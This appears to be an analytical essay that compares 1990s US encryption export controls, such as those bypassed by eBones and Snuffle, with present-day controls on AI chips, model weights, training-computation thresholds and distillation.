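By September 1990 Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, had put the encryption back. His announcement, which a colleague forwarded in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)* (Oxbrow, 1990), offered a patch that restored the calls and a DES library he had written. Together they took up about 49 kilobytes compressed, compared with 666 kilobytes for the complete program, eBones. Atkins remembered the job as a lot of work. Young warned that he had tested eBones on only one type of computer and that his DES routines did not yet match MIT's. He expected to fix the mismatch soon using MIT's own routines, which came in compiled form with Ultrix, Digital's operating system.

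The control failed for different reasons with Snuffle and Bones. A hash function suitable for Snuffle, or a MAC suitable for chaffing, already produces the random-looking output that secrecy requires, and a short program can use it to keep messages secret. If a government doesn't control the component, it can control only the short program, which a competent programmer anywhere can rewrite. Bones contained no cryptography to convert. Its encryption came from Australia, where Young could program DES himself, and the export rules only kept the United States from supplying the work of fitting DES into Kerberos.

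### Controls on the connection points

Officials classified programs like Snuffle by what they did. They also tried to control hooks, the places where encryption could be plugged in, to stop people abroad from adding it to American products. For years developers did not know exactly what was forbidden. Atkins understood the rules to forbid exporting encryption routines or the functions that called them.

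According to *Proposed Extensions to TLS for OpenPGP* (1997), a mailing-list discussion among developers, the NSA had told NCSA, the maker of an early web server, that hooks for encryption were illegal. NCSA removed them and passed the advice on to the Apache Group, which removed them from its own server. The government reportedly later denied giving the advice. One participant had looked into whether hooks were legal while writing an encrypting version of Apache and had found no definite answer, but the Apache Group would not take the risk.

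Another participant, who signed as Ned, read the regulations much as Hecker later did and doubted they covered a general-purpose plug-in system. He also thought the uncertainty suited the government, because it frightened companies away from designs that a clear rule would have allowed.

The Commerce Department began to explain the distinction between open and closed cryptographic interfaces in September 1999. Under the guidance quoted in Broiles (1999), *No liberalization for source code, API's*, open interfaces would still need case-by-case licences, while closed ones would qualify for a licence exception after a technical review. The rule of 19 October 2000 in the Federal Register (2000) defined an open interface as a mechanism designed to let customers or others insert cryptography without the manufacturer's help. Interfaces limited to a fixed set of algorithms and key lengths were not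 open, and neither were general programming interfaces that accepted both cryptographic and other modules.

The department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), from the same day, confirms that an open interface is "crypto-with-a-hole", the older name for a product with a gap where encryption could go. A manufacturer could close the interface with a binding mechanism such as a digital signature, so that the product would run only encryption modules the manufacturer had signed. Microsoft's CryptoAPI was understood to work this way, so a foreign programmer could write a module but could not run it without Microsoft's approval.

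The same document covers "dormant cryptography", which a manufacturer builds into a product and leaves inactive until someone adds a separate component or program. The control applied to both the product and whatever activated the cryptography, so an exporter could not avoid the rules by shipping the two separately.

By then the control on interfaces had large gaps. Under the October rule, companies could send products with open interfaces to any user in 23 countries and to foreign subsidiaries of US firms. They needed a licence for other destinations, but the restriction did not apply to publicly available source code. MIT could therefore have published the Kerberos source with its DES routines and calls intact after notifying the bureau. Companies could still export general plug-in systems, as Ned had expected. None of these controls would have affected Charles, because he adds chaff to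 packets on the network and needs no connection point in Alice's software.

### Why the government relaxed the rules

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) puts the growth of the internet first among the causes. Online business needed encryption, and the internet made the spread of software harder to control. Open-source software made control harder still, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an open operating system far more easily than to a closed one. The government also wanted to buy commercial products with strong security, which manufacturers had less reason to build if they could not export them. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, but the dates of the main concessions support much of their account.

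Congress was a growing threat to the policy. None of the encryption bills of 1997 and 1998 reached a floor vote, according to the Bureau of Export Administration. In 1999, a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees and was on its way to the floor when Vice President Gore announced a similar change. Diffie and Landau thought the administration gave in to keep control of the rules, which it would have lost under a statute. They added that Gore was running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

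The courts added pressure through Bernstein's case. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but it never did. After the January 2000 rule, the government argued that the dispute was moot. Diffie and Landau thought this postponed the danger that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code.

Foreign competition clearly influenced the final step. In June 2000 the European Union decided to end controls on encryption exports among its members and to its close trading partners. The United States announced a matching change on 17 July, and the *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* gives the competitiveness of American exporters as a reason for it. Reinsch had already said in 1998 that export controls were unlikely to succeed unless other countries joined in. If foreign companies took over the market, the United States would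 lose both the sales and the security benefits.

There is no sign that Rivest's paper influenced any of these decisions. Diffie and Landau do not mention it in their explanation of the change. Reinsch discussed authentication and encryption in the same speech, nine months after the paper appeared, but did not mention it either. He said the administration had begun an intensive dialogue with industry in March 1998, the month Rivest published, but he linked this to market conditions and the needs of law enforcement. Bellare and Boldyreva wrote in 2000 that the scheme had received a lot of political attention, but this is evidence only that people in the debate knew about it.

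The paper also did not change the reasons the controls worked. Diffie and Landau explained that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and avoided the expense of separate domestic and foreign versions. Security was difficult to add to a finished product. Export rules could therefore keep strong encryption out of products sold at home as well as abroad, even though eBones had shown in 1990 that a determined programmer could put it back.

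## Controls on AI chips and models that can be assembled from permitted components

People who cite the encryption controls in debates about AI mostly treat them as a warning. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that the controls failed. Knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software, industry objected, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. They say the usual lesson is that export controls work badly on software that people can copy for almost nothing. They expect the same trouble with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone with enough hardware can run them.

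The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, also calls the encryption controls a cautionary tale for open-source technology. In a passage quoted in *Curbing Code*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, it complains that the controls made innocent internet users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence of any benefit. *Curbing Code* dates the loosening of the controls to 1996, but the real concessions came between 1998 and 2000.

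*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) used the cryptography precedent to predict what governments would do. AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The paper therefore suggested that governments might start with similar controls, although it noted that export controls on cryptography had been difficult. A security practitioner made the same comparison in ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, after the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026.

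The precedent can also support controls on things other than software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published weights are more like encryption than like uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and that governments should concentrate on hardware, which they can inspect. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which deals with military uses of AI, notes that the encryption debate ended in liberalisation. But it also says that existing controls already cover many components of AI systems, and it recommends that any new controls focus on training data.

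The encryption controls kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for years, as Diffie and Landau explained, even though a programmer could put it back. It is therefore too simple to say that the controls failed. AI controls with the same record would delay the spread of a capability without stopping it, and some supporters of chip controls seek only a delay. No published work on AI controls appears to cite Rivest's scheme itself.

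### Performance density

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Like the rules on open cryptographic interfaces, the limit on connection speed targeted the means of joining parts together. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed products for China that stayed within that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

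A year later BIS, the Commerce agency that runs the export rules, dropped the connection limit and added a measure called performance density. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that buyers could otherwise get around the rule by ordering a larger number of weaker chips that, "if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips".

The rule uses two measures:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2,400. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.
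- **Performance density** is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Only circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.

BIS set these thresholds, with the stricter licensing terms for entry 3A090.a:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
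| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres has only half the TPP needed to reach the 4,800 limit. But its density is 2,400 ÷ 300 = 8, which is above 5.92, so it still falls under the stricter entry.

Density works here because it stays the same when chips are combined or split. Two of these chips have a total TPP of 4,800 and a total area of 600 square millimetres, so their density is still 8. Splitting a powerful design into several smaller chips lowers the TPP of each chip but not its density.

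However, CSET found that the new criteria covered many more chips, including fast gaming chips and slower data-centre chips, not just those needed to train the most advanced models. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. It also let exporters send some of the remaining chips to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

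The density limit makes combining chips expensive but doesn't rule it out, so BIS overstated its effect in writing that it "prevents" the workaround. Buyers can still combine less dense chips, but they need more silicon for the same total performance, and usually more electricity and more connections.

The 2023 rule also dealt with products with built-in encryption that exceed the AI chip thresholds. BIS gave them separate paragraphs within the encryption entries and excluded them from the licence exception that most encryption products now use.

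### From single chips to data centres

Two rules from 2026 changed how the US applies these measures. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales to China. BIS had normally refused licences for advanced chips, but it now agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 limit that still determines which chips need a licence.

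The relaxation applies only if the chip is already on sale in the United States and exports do not delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The earlier controls left a gap for remote use, and BIS had noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were using controlled chips in data centres outside China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this directly. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The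 requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equal to 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together, so the rule covers the assembled system as well as its parts. As with encryption in the 1990s, a foreign-made product is not exempt just because its American share is small.

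The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. US-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

### What it costs to combine weaker chips

To train a large model on many chips, developers divide the work among them. The chips repeatedly exchange results, and any time they spend waiting for each other is lost. Slower chips make this worse because the same job needs more of them, which means more cables and switches and more failures.

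A system built from many slower chips can use much more electricity for the same amount of computing. The Chinese company Huawei built its CloudMatrix 384 from 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as the Nvidia chips it competes with. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the system was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used almost four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much electricity for each operation. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site filled with Huawei systems would do about 43% as much computing as one filled with Nvidia's.

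These figures compare peak speeds, which no training run reaches. Huawei engineers reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that about 6,000 Ascend chips ran at 30% of their theoretical speed while training a large language model. Meta had reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia chips. Huawei could still train a large model, but the gap suggests that it lost some time as well as power. The comparison is only a rough guide because the models have different designs.

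Whether such losses matter depends on what the controls are for. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judges that the chip controls had worked reasonably well until then, though they could backfire in the long run. It adds that even leading supporters tend to agree that the controls will not stop China from developing frontier models, the most advanced of their time. The Chinese company DeepSeek's v3 and r1 models had already partly shown this. Supporters instead want to deny China the economic benefits of using AI everywhere, which takes enormous amounts of computing.

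If computing costs twice as much, an economy can buy only half as much of it on the same budget, but a government that badly wants one military model can pay double. The chip controls are therefore much better suited to limiting the total amount of AI in a country than to keeping a particular dangerous capability out of it.

### Training thresholds for models

Governments have also tried to define powerful models by training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second without interruption, would take about 116 days to reach it.

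The Biden administration used this number in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which placed model weights under US export control for the first time. The rule covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The 1990s encryption rules were stricter in this respect, because they controlled software even after its author had published it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule. In November 2026, BIS wrote that nobody had ever enforced it and issued a rule formally removing the entry for model weights.

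BIS can still control a model by naming it, without using a computation threshold. It did this on 12 June 2026, when it told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find and exploit software flaws.

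State laws do use thresholds, but to impose safety duties, not to restrict exports. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model), reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold.

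This prevents a developer from dividing one large training run into stages and counting them separately. SB 53 reserves the term "frontier developer" for those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, so fine-tuning a frontier model does not by itself make a company a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

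The computation behind a distilled model is harder to count. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn much of what the teacher does with far less computation, because the teacher's developer has already done the most computation-intensive work. SB 53 does not mention distillation, and a total of the computation used to train the student leaves out what was used to train the teacher.

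New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered distillation. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the new model's computation cost more than $5 million, even if that computation was far below 10²⁶ operations. The definition therefore considered where a model's capability came from as well as the computation used in the last step. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

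All these definitions apply to one model at a time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even when each is judged safe by itself.

### How close the comparison is

Rivest's parts combine to provide full-strength confidentiality, with almost no overhead in the most efficient version of his scheme. Huawei's system, by contrast, needs more than twice the electricity per operation. A chip limit can therefore make the assembled system worse even if it doesn't prevent anyone from building it.

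Chip performance is also a matter of degree, so officials can restrict the fastest chips and leave most others alone. They could not have restricted authentication this way, because a MAC strong enough to stop forged payments was also strong enough for chaffing. Limiting its strength would have exposed to forgery the banks that the exemption was meant to help.

Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical goods. BIS can cap sales to China at half of American sales and have a laboratory test samples from each shipment. Neither measure would make sense for a MAC program, because a buyer with one copy can make as many more as they like. Counting chips is still imperfect because buyers might resell them, and new licences cover countries where this is a risk.

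The number of suppliers also matters. In the 1990s, companies in many countries sold encryption. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. This gives the United States far more influence over most of the world than it had with encryption, but China is the main target of the controls.

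Restrictions may also encourage other countries to build their own supply. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where the United States could deny its GPS signal in a crisis. Russia, China and even America's European allies built alternatives, for tens of billions of dollars in all. Like a satellite navigation system, a new chip industry is much harder to create than Bernstein's Snuffle or Young's eBones, programs that a single programmer could write, so chip controls can delay other countries for longer than the encryption controls did.

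Published models are closer to the encryption case. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within days. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Publishing the weights spreads a real but weaker version of the capability, and export controls cannot recall the files afterward.

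Such a model is much easier to copy than to run. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes, about four million times the size of the compressed eBones program. Running it for many users takes a lot of advanced chips, which supports the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* for controlling hardware, but only for large models and heavy use. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, where the chip rules have no effect.

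Distillation falls between chips and encryption in how easily it can be controlled. The developer of a student model needs only the teacher model's answers, which any customer can buy, much as Bernstein needed only a hash function that Xerox freely exported. But the student is usually weaker than its teacher, and collecting enough answers takes many requests, which the company that runs the teacher may notice and respond to by closing the accounts. Once the student is trained, though, its developer can copy it as easily as any other software.

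Closed models that run on their developers' computers have no close parallel in the encryption case. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to comply with the June directive, so it switched off both models for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and over several years they may be right. But for those weeks the government cut off access worldwide, which it could not have done with an encryption program already on people's disks. It also cut off American users and allied governments, who had built the models into their work and received no warning.
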